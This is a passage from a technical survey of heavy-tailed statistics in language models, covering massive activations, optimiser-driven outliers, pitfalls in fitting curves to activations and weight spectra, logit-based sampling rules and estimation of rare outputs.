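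These activations vary little across texts. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. A histogram of that coordinate at the first token would show a narrow peak far from zero. The peak becomes a tail only when we pool these values with those from other tokens or coordinates. If the coordinate spiked on one token in every 4,096, its excess kurtosis across tokens would be about 4,090. A search for high-kurtosis directions would find this coordinate early, but the coordinate would mostly indicate where a text begins.

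In 2026, several groups worked out how these values arise. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) followed them through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the residual stream, where they persist because later blocks add far less to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

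The main source is a gated feedforward block. For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the gate's curved function leaves its input almost unchanged. Each neuron then multiplies two weighted sums of the input vector h, and the block's output on coordinate k is approximately

λₖ(s·h)²,

where s is a fixed direction and λₖ is a very large number for a few coordinates. Those coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together. Doubling the input along s makes the spike four times as large.

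The first token usually triggers this because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. An attention block therefore applies the same linear operation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards s. In all seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption about the gate in six models and found that it roughly held in only one. They traced the spikes to a single coordinate of the vector entering the block. In one Llama 3.2 1B example, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When they fed the block random numbers, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1,742.

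Mao and colleagues also proved that when one input coordinate has a large value x, the block's output grows as x² times a fixed combination of its neurons' output vectors. For coordinate 894, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the squared weights in that combination. Although the two groups disagree about the gate, they agree that the block squares a moderately large input, which is another case of multiplication creating long tails.

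Roger is right that a very small number of parts produces the most extreme values. But those values act as a nearly constant offset, so they cannot explain why the model answers "Paris" to one prompt and "Rome" to another.

The offset does have a use in attention. The weights that an attention head gives to different tokens must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to attend to something. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Massive activations make a sink easy to recognise. They dominate the vector's length, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates to nearly zero and leaves all tokens with massive activations with almost the same vector.

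Massive activations develop on a different schedule from the rest of the histogram. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had no massive activations at the start of training. In most middle layers the ratio was still rising when training ended, whereas in the shallowest and deepest layers it peaked early and then fell. The logistic shape of Pythia's histograms had formed much earlier, so the outliers and the rest of the histogram may need different explanations.

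In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that large values drifted between coordinates early in training and later settled in a few. They also compared a standard Qwen model with one that uses linear attention, which doesn't force attention weights to sum to 1. The linear-attention model had lighter tails overall, but small blocks of its values still had high kurtosis.

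### How the optimiser and normalisation create outliers

In principle, the residual stream has no privileged basis, since we can rotate it freely. Yet outliers concentrate in particular coordinates, so something in training must favour the axes. The main suspected cause is Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. An optimiser updates the weights using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients.

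If we rotate the axes, plain gradient descent produces the same training run in rotated form, but Adam does not. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), it moves equally along both axes. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the step is entirely along the original first axis. Adam therefore gives the coordinate axes a special role that the architecture does not.

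Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). According to He and colleagues, outliers appeared in their models whichever common normalisation layer they used, and training with random rotations reduced them.

He and colleagues then varied both the optimiser and the normalisation. They computed kurtosis from the average size of each coordinate, so their scale starts at 1 and isn't comparable with the other figures here. In a 125-million-parameter model, they replaced Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam along rotated axes that it learns from the gradients. Kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1, and perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. They also removed the normalisation layers and stabilised training by other means. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis passed 600, while that of the model without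 them stayed below 10 with about the same loss. These results suggest that the most extreme outliers need both Adam and normalisation.

Some of the shape may still come from the task. He and colleagues derived an identity for n activation vectors with d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1:

n²d × kurtosis + Σ (overlap of coordinates i and j)² = Σ (overlap of inputs a and b)².

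The overlap of two coordinates is the sum of their products over all inputs, and the overlap of two inputs is the sum of their products over all coordinates. The left-hand sum covers only pairs of different coordinates, while the right-hand sum covers all pairs of inputs. Rotating the axes leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so a rotation that lowers kurtosis must increase the overlap between coordinates, and vice versa. Training can also change the right-hand side, which grows when a model represents its inputs more similarly. The coordinates must then become more uneven in size or overlap more. Kurtosis still rose during training in models without normalisation, though to about 20 at most. He and colleagues attributed outliers partly to the structure that the task requires.

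### Removing the tails and keeping the ability

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers altogether. They made three changes to a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model:

- They trained most of the weights with Muon, an optimiser that removes the differences in strength between the gradient matrix's directions and, unlike Adam, doesn't favour the coordinate axes.
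- They gave each normalisation layer one learned scale for the whole vector in place of a separate scale for each coordinate.
- They added a learned matrix after the token embeddings, which they still trained with Adam, to spread any outliers over many coordinates.

After 100 billion tokens of training, the Adam model had an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 and the altered model 0.04. At full precision, the two models averaged 41.5 and 41.4 on ten benchmarks, and the altered model had slightly better perplexity (11.2 against 11.4). Using Muon without the other two changes still gave an excess kurtosis of 1,575.12, so changing the main optimiser was not enough to prevent outliers. Park and colleagues then trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and outliers still did not appear.

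The difference in shape did matter for compression. In the trillion-token comparison, with weights and activations rounded to four bits, the altered model averaged 35.7 and the Adam model averaged 26.5.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation, and the table includes their results. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the studies measure tail weight differently and kurtosis is an unstable statistic.

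| Study | Change | Measure of the tails | Before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Muon, single-scale normalisation and an embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis | 1,818.56 → 0.04 | 11.4 → 11.2 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Extra normalisation of each block's output | Largest activation | 3,818 → 520 | 10.1 → 9.8 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | A bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalisation | Largest activation | 3,818 → 153 | 10.1 → 10.0 |
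| He and colleagues | SOAP in place of Adam | Kurtosis across coordinates | 61.4 → 5.1 | 15.40 → 14.80 |
| He and colleagues | No standard normalisation layers | Kurtosis across coordinates | 61.4 → 12.0 | 15.40 → 14.96 |

Ordinary training settings also changed the size of the spikes in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, and larger spikes were not a sign of a better model. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. Training on twice as much text cut the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5.

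Both groups found that attention sinks remained after they removed massive activations. Park and colleagues found that the heads with sinks in the Adam model gave most other tokens strongly negative attention scores, while the scores in the altered model were more balanced. Attention depends only on the differences between scores, so both distributions can direct a head's attention to the sink.

The model with a kurtosis near zero might rely more on small heuristics than the Adam model does, even though their test scores are equal, and the benchmarks wouldn't reveal it. But its bell curve isn't evidence of this. Once training no longer favours the coordinate axes, they resemble arbitrary directions, and activations along most arbitrary directions look Gaussian whatever the network computes. A fairer comparison would measure activations along the direction of each neuron's input weights and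 check whether they have long tails in both models.

### Starting from the final distribution of weights

Another proposed test is to shuffle the entries within each of a trained model's weight matrices, which preserves only their histograms, and train a new model starting from the result. If the new model learned faster than one starting from ordinary random weights of the same overall size, the shape of the distribution would itself be helping the model learn. If not, the shape would look like a by-product of training.

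Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos ran a related experiment on pruned image classifiers in 2020. They took weights from early in training, shuffled them and continued training. The networks did worse than with the same weights in their original places, so the distribution of the weights alone did not preserve what the networks had gained from early training.

There is little reason to expect a larger benefit in language models. GPT-2's final weights already have a nearly Gaussian histogram, much like random starting weights, and shuffling them would destroy the power law in their singular values. A more demanding test would keep the singular values and randomise only the singular vectors. Neither test is likely to reproduce massive activations from the start of training, because those depend on exactly where the large weights are. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, one neuron must have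 both large input weights from coordinate 894 and large output weights to the few coordinates that spike.

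## How can fitting a curve to activations mislead?

Researchers get the logistic, Laplace and Student t shapes they report for activations by fitting curves. An analyst collects values, looks at a plot, runs a test and summarises the tails, and each step can produce a misleading shape.

### Pooling

Levinson's choice to ignore dimension can lengthen the tails by mixing different coordinates, and it also greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

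Suppose each of the 200 sentences in one of Levinson's pools had 20 tokens. In GPT-2-medium, with 1,024 coordinates, the pool would hold 4.1 million values, but only 4,000 for any single coordinate. Those 4,000 values are not independent, because tokens in the same sentence resemble each other. If a coordinate's values at any two tokens of a sentence have a correlation of 0.3, the 4,000 values estimate its average only as precisely as about 600 independent values would (4,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3)). The sample size for a claim about how an activation varies from input to input is therefore nearer 600 than 4.1 million.

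*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) documents a case in which pooling lengthened the tails. Training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each weight's gradient changes from batch to batch. When the weights of LeNet, a small image classifier, were held fixed, the gradients pooled across weights usually followed a power law. But the gradients of a single weight across batches were Gaussian for 66.8% of the weights and followed a power law for none. The paper argues that this difference may explain why researchers had disagreed about whether gradients are heavy-tailed.

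### Judging by eye

A Gaussian drawn over logistic data can seem to fit well even though the tails are very different. If the two distributions have the same standard deviation, their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than 2.3 percentage points. On a histogram ten centimetres tall, the logistic curve is 0.3 millimetres high at four standard deviations from the mean and the Gaussian is 0.03 millimetres high, so both look like zero.

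A logarithmic vertical axis makes the tails of a histogram visible but can distort them. If we sort a million Gaussian values into bins a tenth of a standard deviation wide, the expected count per bin falls below one beyond about 4.6 standard deviations. Each bin past that point is either empty, and so missing from the plot, or holds at least one value. The visible bins therefore stop falling, and the tail looks heavier than it is. The same axis compresses the middle of the histogram, so a second peak that holds many of the values can look like a small bump.

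A quantile plot, which needs no bins, pairs each sorted value with the value a reference distribution would give at the same rank. The points form a straight line if the shapes match, and the ends bend away from the line if the data have heavier tails. The largest of a million values is typically about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean for a Gaussian and 7.8 for a logistic, so the bend is easy to see. However, the ends of the plot depend on only a few values, and one outlier can stretch the axis until the rest of the data looks like a flat line.

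Conjecture's quantile plots of the Pythia models' weights showed that a power law fit poorly even after training had moved the weights away from a Gaussian. Most of the distribution still looked Gaussian, but the tails seemed heavier than those of any curve the researchers tried. A mixture of groups of weights with different spreads could produce this pattern, in which case no single simple curve would fit both the middle and the tails.

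The researchers also tried more flexible curves, but the fits failed for numerical reasons. One curve added a fourth-power term to the exponent of the Gaussian. This term must be positive to make the tails heavier, but then the density grows without limit far from the centre, so the curve is not a probability distribution. This may explain why the fit failed. A reader suggested using a Student t distribution instead, because its degrees of freedom control the weight of the tails and could be plotted against training time.

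### Too many values and too short a list

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between a curve's cumulative distribution and that of the data. At the usual 5% level, it rejects the curve if this gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of values. For a million values, the limit is 0.14 percentage points. Activations in a real network almost certainly differ from any simple formula by more than that somewhere, so with enough values the test rejects every simple family of curves, including those that describe the data well enough for most purposes.

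Dependence between values also causes false rejections. If a million values carry only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the gap is typically about 0.9 percentage points even when the curve is exactly right, which is more than six times the limit. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) explains that such tests assume independence as well as the curve, so a rejection may mean that the values are dependent rather than that the curve is wrong. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the example of a time series that follows a power law by construction but fails the standard test.

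Analysts can avoid absolute tests of fit by fitting several curves and reporting the best, as Levinson did, but the best of them can still fit badly. If the data have two humps and the only candidates are a Gaussian, a logistic and a Laplace, one of them will rank first even though each has only one hump.

The usual way to compare two fitted curves is a likelihood ratio. For each value, we divide the first curve's density by the second's and take the logarithm, then add up the results. A positive total favours the first curve. If the data are logistic, the logarithm for a logistic against a Gaussian averages 0.014 per value. A thousand independent values give a total of about 14, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

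A million independent values would give a total of about 14,000, with a standard deviation of about 220. If the million values are a thousand values copied a thousand times each, the total has the same average but a standard deviation of about 7,000. The copies add no evidence, yet a formula that assumes independence would put the result about 65 standard deviations from zero.

These comparisons unfairly favour flexible families of curves. The generalised logistic includes the ordinary logistic as a special case, so its best fit to the same data can never be worse. To remove this advantage, we use held-out likelihood, estimating each curve's parameters on some of the texts and computing the likelihood on the others. We must keep each text entirely in one set, because tokens from the same sentence are too similar to serve as a fresh test.

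To check whether the winner fits well in absolute terms, we can use a bootstrap test:

1. Fit the curve to the data and measure the largest gap.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted curve, each as large as the real one.
3. Fit the curve again to each artificial data set and measure the gap from its own fit.
4. Take the share of artificial gaps that are larger than the real one as the p-value.

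Refitting matters because a curve lies closer to the data used to fit it. The standard limit of 1.36/√n doesn't account for this, so it is too high. The simulation also requires independent values, and the simplest safeguard is to use one token from each text.

### Straight lines on log-log axes

Claims that a tail is heavy in the strict sense often rest on a log-log plot. A power law has density p(x) ∝ x^(−α), so ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, which is a straight line of slope −α on such a plot. The exponent α is one more than the tail index defined earlier.

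Other curves also look straight on these axes, especially over a short range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three cumulative plots looked roughly straight. Measuring the slope is also unreliable. When they fitted a line to the histogram of 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5, they estimated α as 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins of increasing width. The standard errors were only 0.05 and 0.02, far smaller than the actual errors. Maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed values most probable, gave 2.50.

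Clauset and colleagues recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. **Choose the cut-off.** Most data follow a power law only above some minimum, if at all. For each candidate x_min, discard the smaller values, fit a power law to the rest, and measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. Keep the x_min with the smallest gap.
2. **Estimate the exponent.** For the n values at or above x_min, the maximum-likelihood estimate is α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min), with a standard error of about (α̂ − 1)/√n.
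3. **Test the fit.** Run a bootstrap test in which the artificial data follow the fitted power law above x_min and repeat randomly chosen real values below it. Choose a new cut-off and exponent for each artificial data set. Reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.
4. **Compare alternatives.** Use likelihood ratios to compare the power law with a lognormal, an exponential and other candidates above the cut-off. If the ratio is too close to zero for its standard deviation, the data can't separate the two curves.

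They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. It ruled out a power law for seven, including the sizes of wildfires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Of the other 17, only word frequencies in *Moby Dick* fitted a power law well and had no plausible alternative. The lognormal was especially hard to exclude because the two curves are almost equal over a realistic range.

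A high cut-off makes a power law harder to reject, because it leaves fewer values to test. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 values to estimate the exponent. In a deliberately difficult case, they needed about 1,000 values above the cut-off to locate it well. With 100 values or fewer, their test could not rule out a power law even when the data were exponential.

### The spectra of weight matrices

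Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based their theory of neural networks, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, on power-law fits to trained weights. For each weight matrix W, they take the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, and fit a power law with exponent α to the largest ones. The theory holds that training builds up correlations among the weights, which lengthen the tail of the eigenvalue distribution, and that a smaller α is a sign of a better model, at least when α is between 2 and 6. If so, anyone could judge a model from its weights, without test data.

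*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 architectures. The exponent, α, fell between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of cases. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) uses the average of α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. It notes that α alone predicts quality less well when models differ in depth.

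*SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, treats α = 2 as a critical value on the grounds that the variance is infinite below it. But with this definition of α, the variance is already infinite at α = 3, and the mean becomes infinite at α = 2. The variance threshold is 2 for the tail index, which is easy to confuse with α.

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) examined about 150 image classifiers from a public contest. In every group of models with equal depth, a smaller α went with higher accuracy. When they pooled models of different depths, the trend reversed in one of the contest's two tasks. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

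The shape of the matrix also biases the estimate. For a square matrix of independent random entries, the eigenvalues spread from 0 to 4 times their average. For a 512 × 100 matrix, the size of the last layer in one common image classifier, they spread only from 0.31 to 2.08 times the average. Because the second spectrum is narrower even before training, its fitted α tends to be larger, which can make a well-trained layer look undertrained.

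Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, proposed cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of height to width and fitting the combined eigenvalues. They used the new estimates to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights deleted, perplexity was 79.4, compared with 96.0 under the old estimates. The correction is useful in practice, but the lower perplexity doesn't show that the eigenvalues follow a power law.

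Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tested how well similar statistics predict the accuracy a model loses on data unlike its training data. When they pooled all 116 models, a single statistic had an average rank correlation of 0.245 with this drop in accuracy. When they divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method and chose the best statistic for each group, the average rose to 0.824. The direction of the relationship differed between groups.

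Choosing the best statistic after seeing the results inflates such correlations, particularly in small groups. Two groups of five models had perfect correlations. Any given statistic would achieve this by chance one time in 60, and Bae and colleagues had several statistics to choose from. The number of parameters alone had an average correlation of 0.686 and did at least as well as the chosen statistic in six groups. In the method's favour, Bae and colleagues recorded a predicted direction for EEG, genomic and protein models before testing them, and all three predictions were correct.

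Mahoney and other supporters of the theory have since tried to explain why spectra should predict quality. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a measure from the weights of the last layer. For m eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ, its simplest form is, up to a constant,

½ ln [ (λ₁ + … + λₘ)/m ÷ (λ₁ × … × λₘ)^(1/m) ],

which is half the logarithm of their ordinary average divided by their geometric average. Lower values should mean better models. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across image models, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.66 in either direction occurs by chance about one time in six, and one of 0.77 about one time in ten.

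Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure failed for vision transformers and for models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. To track image models during training, they also had to set one parameter using the point of lowest test error, so that part of the analysis needed test data. Their results offer little support for power laws in particular, because the measure is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal, the opposite of a heavy tail, and the distribution they fit to the spectra ends in an exponential tail.

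A month later, in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) challenged the link between α and quality by replacing single layers of trained models with random weights. For many layers of GPT-2, this hardly changed the model's predictions, even though it moved the layer's α far outside the range from 2 to 6. A defender of the theory could reply that a replaceable layer has learned little, so a poor α describes it correctly.

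Another of their experiments is harder to rebut. They trained small handwritten-digit classifiers with fixed singular values, which kept α in every layer between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. All three groups reached similar accuracy, though lower than with ordinary training. A "good" α was therefore not necessary for good performance, at least in these networks.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio comparisons that Clauset and colleagues recommend. The table gives the number of weight matrices for which each comparison favoured one of the curves.

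| Model | Comparison | Power law favoured | Alternative favoured | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Lognormal | 0 | 3 | 46 |
| GPT-2 | Exponential | 7 | 3 | 39 |
| GPT-2 Large | Lognormal | 0 | 0 | 145 |
| GPT-2 Large | Exponential | 14 | 0 | 131 |
| Pythia-1B | Lognormal | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Pythia-1B | Exponential | 5 | 0 | 59 |

For most matrices, the researchers could not even distinguish a power law from an exponential using the eigenvalues. When they combined the eigenvalues of 100 small networks, giving up to 51,200 per layer, the lognormal fit better than the power law in every layer. These tests assume independent values, but the eigenvalues of one matrix tend not to lie close together, so the p-values are approximate.

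The exponent α can still be useful as a label. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and V., 2026) uses the shape of the spectrum to trace which models descend from which, and a label only has to be stable for that. But if researchers can change α without changing what the network does, α alone can't show whether the network computes with many heuristics or few mechanisms.

### Kurtosis and outliers

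A single extreme value can determine a sample's kurtosis. A sample of 4,095 standard Gaussian values has a kurtosis of about 3, and adding one value of 1,000 raises it to about 4,060.

The result is close to the largest possible. If x₁, …, xₙ are the values' distances from their mean, then

kurtosis = n × Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)².

Expanding (Σxᵢ²)² gives Σxᵢ⁴ plus products that are never negative, so Σxᵢ⁴ can't exceed (Σxᵢ²)², and the kurtosis can't exceed n. Raising the outlier from 1,000 to 10,000 would therefore hardly change the kurtosis.

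The limit makes a kurtosis figure hard to interpret, or to compare between studies, without the number of values used to compute it. If we pool the same outlier with a million Gaussian values instead of 4,095, the kurtosis rises to about 250,000, although the outlier is a much smaller part of the data.

A ratio of quantiles is much more robust to outliers. One choice is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles divided by the distance between the 25th and 75th. An outlier counts only as one more value above the 99th percentile, however large it is.

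L-moments are a compromise between the two. They use averages of sorted values without raising them to any power. To find the L-kurtosis, we draw four values at random, sort them as a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d, and average (d − 3c + 3b − a)/4 over many draws. We then divide that average by half the average distance between two random values. The result lies between −0.25 and 1 and, unlike kurtosis, exists for any distribution with a finite mean.

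| Distribution | Kurtosis | Quantile ratio | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| Laplace | 6 | 5.6 | 0.24 |
| 4,095 Gaussian values and one of 1,000 | about 4,060 | 3.4 | 0.39 |

The outlier leaves the quantile ratio unchanged but moves the L-kurtosis well past the Laplace value, so L-moments are less sensitive to outliers than kurtosis but still affected by them. The quantile ratio can't detect massive activations at all. An analyst who wants to describe both the bulk of the histogram and its outliers has to report them separately.

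### A protocol for fitting activations

1. Fix the coordinate or direction and let the text vary. Take one token from each text, and repeat the analysis for many coordinates instead of pooling them.
2. Treat the number of texts as the sample size. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole texts.
3. Find the outliers before fitting anything. Record their coordinates and tokens, and run the analysis with and without them.
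4. Draw the histogram on ordinary and logarithmic axes, and add a quantile plot. Plot simulated samples of the same size from the fitted curve for comparison.
5. Fit several families by maximum likelihood, including at least one mixture, and compare them on texts that played no part in the fitting.
6. Run a bootstrap test on the winner. Report the size of the largest gap as well as the p-value.
7. Before claiming a power-law tail, follow all four steps of the Clauset procedure and report how many values lie above the cut-off.
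8. Give a quantile ratio alongside any kurtosis, and give the number of values used for both.

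## What can be learned from the shape of a model's outputs?

Researchers have also drawn conclusions about how models work from the shapes of their outputs. They have studied the logits for a single next token, success rates over repeated attempts at a problem, and success rates on tasks of different lengths. Conclusions about outputs are easier to check than conclusions about activations, because we can often collect more outputs and see whether the conclusion holds.

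### A bell curve in the logits

When a language model writes, a sampling rule picks each token using the model's probabilities. The software first divides every logit by a number called the temperature, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal and the text more random. In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) based a sampling rule on the shape of the logit distribution. They plotted all the logits that Llama 3 8B produced at one step of a maths problem. Most formed a bell curve, but a few were much higher, the highest about ten standard deviations above the mean. They called the bell curve the noisy region because a Gaussian shape often indicates random noise. They called the few high logits the informative region.

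Their rule keeps only tokens with a logit of at least M − nσ, where M is the highest logit, σ is the standard deviation of all the logits, and n is usually 1. On a set of school maths problems at temperature 3, Llama 3 8B answered 75% correctly with this rule and none with top-p, a common rule that keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed total probability.

The histogram is weaker evidence for two separate regions than it looks. A single smooth distribution with an exponential tail could also produce a score ten standard deviations above the mean, without any boundary between noise and information. Llama 3 scores about 128,000 tokens, and the largest of that many Gaussian values is typically only 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a single Gaussian can't explain such a score. The typical largest value is 8.1 standard deviations above the mean for a Laplace distribution and 11.1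 for an exponential one.

The bell curve isn't necessarily noise either. The histogram shows all the tokens' stored vectors projected onto the direction of the final vector. Under the conditions of Diaconis and Freedman's theorem, most such projections look Gaussian even if the stored vectors are highly structured.

Later measurements disagree about the shape. A quantile plot in *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) shows logits closer to a Student t than to a Gaussian. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the 2,000 highest logits at each step in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The r-th highest was close to

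μ − α ln r,

which means that the number of logits above x falls exponentially as x rises. The line explained about 99% of the variance. However, it explained about 99% for Gaussian random numbers too, and 97% for exponential ones, so the good fit doesn't identify the distribution.

Narashiman and colleagues therefore focused on the slope, α. It was between 1.41 and 1.70 in the trained models, compared with about 0.2 in untrained Pythia models and 0.3 in Gaussian samples. About two-thirds of the rise in Pythia happened in the first 512 of 143,000 training steps. But doubling every logit also doubles α. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives a slope of 0.3, so one with a standard deviation of 5 would give 1.5. We therefore can't tell from the slope alone whether training changed the shape of the distribution or only its spread.

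The fit also does not rule out large errors on a few tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the root-mean-square error over the 2,000 ranks was 0.13. A line could have that error and still miss the highest logit by 5.8 if it fitted all the others exactly. That miss would change the top token's odds by a factor of about 330.

The text itself could determine the shape, which is a deeper problem for any inference about mechanisms. Narashiman and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor's logits would equal the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities, plus a constant. Two perfect predictors would therefore have the same logit histogram for a given text, apart from a shift, even if one used a single algorithm and the other a million heuristics.

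### Why the sampling rule works

The success of top-nσ doesn't confirm the noise explanation. Raising the temperature divides σ and every logit's distance from the top by the same number, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found that this stability is what matters. At one step in a story by Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens top-p allowed from 4 to 51,845, while top-nσ still allowed 3. At temperature 2, coding agents built on three Qwen3.5 models fixed 46% to 62% of a fresh set of 100 software issues with top-nσ and none with top-p. At temperature 1, most rules performed about equally well.

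They then had other rules choose which tokens to keep at temperature 1 and raised the temperature only afterwards. Three rules that had collapsed at high temperatures now maintained their quality up to temperature 3. One of them, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, and does not use a Gaussian bulk.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ mostly reflects the thousands of irrelevant tokens and so puts the boundary in the wrong place. Their rule instead sets the boundary at a sharp drop among the highest logits. It is also unaffected by temperature and was more accurate than top-nσ in most of their tests. A Gaussian bulk is therefore not well established, and good sampling does not depend on it.

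### Predicting outputs too rare to see

If a fitted curve described a model's logits well, we could use it to estimate the chance of outputs that are too rare to observe. Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They generated random token sequences in eight styles, such as Python code and Spanish text. For each style and model, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first as often as once in 100,000 inputs or as rarely as once in a billion. They measured these frequencies by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

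Their simplest method records the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, fits a Gaussian to it, and calculates how often the gap should reach zero. Even after they tuned the formula on known answers, it barely beat guessing the same probability for every token. This far into the tail, an error in the assumed shape can change the estimate enormously. If zero is five standard deviations above the average gap, a Gaussian gives a probability of one in 3.5 million, whereas a logistic gives one in 8,700.

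A more flexible method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final vector into two uncorrelated pieces. It then combines each input's first piece with every input's second piece, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the pieces are independent, but uncorrelated pieces can still depend on each other. QLD did better than the Gaussian but worse than importance sampling, which doesn't fit a curve to the activations. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the target token, then gives each success less weight to correct for this.

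Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that QLD's estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method fits an explicit distribution to the activations and approaches the rare event in stages, multiplying several moderate probabilities instead of estimating one tiny one. The error during tuning was typically about five times as large with a Gaussian as with a Student t. The Student t still led to some severe underestimates, which they traced to a poor match in the tails.

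The methods rank differently depending on how we score them. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero, and Parulekar and Liu's method had a lower error than all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models, under a measure that penalises over- and underestimates about equally. But QLD beat it when the measure penalised underestimates much more heavily, because QLD tends to overestimate.

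Extrapolation may still be the only option in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given output. Importance sampling would find no successes, but treating the output as random would give a good estimate. The benchmark shows that a fitted tail can be useful, but that a good fit to ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare ones. Checking that accuracy required running the models billions of times, and a token with a probability of one in a billion still appeared only about four times.

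### Repeated attempts at a problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But in 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues found a power law when they averaged over many problems. The negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts fell roughly as a power of k. When failures are rare, this quantity is close to the average failure rate.

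Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by the spread of difficulty. The simplest case has p spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

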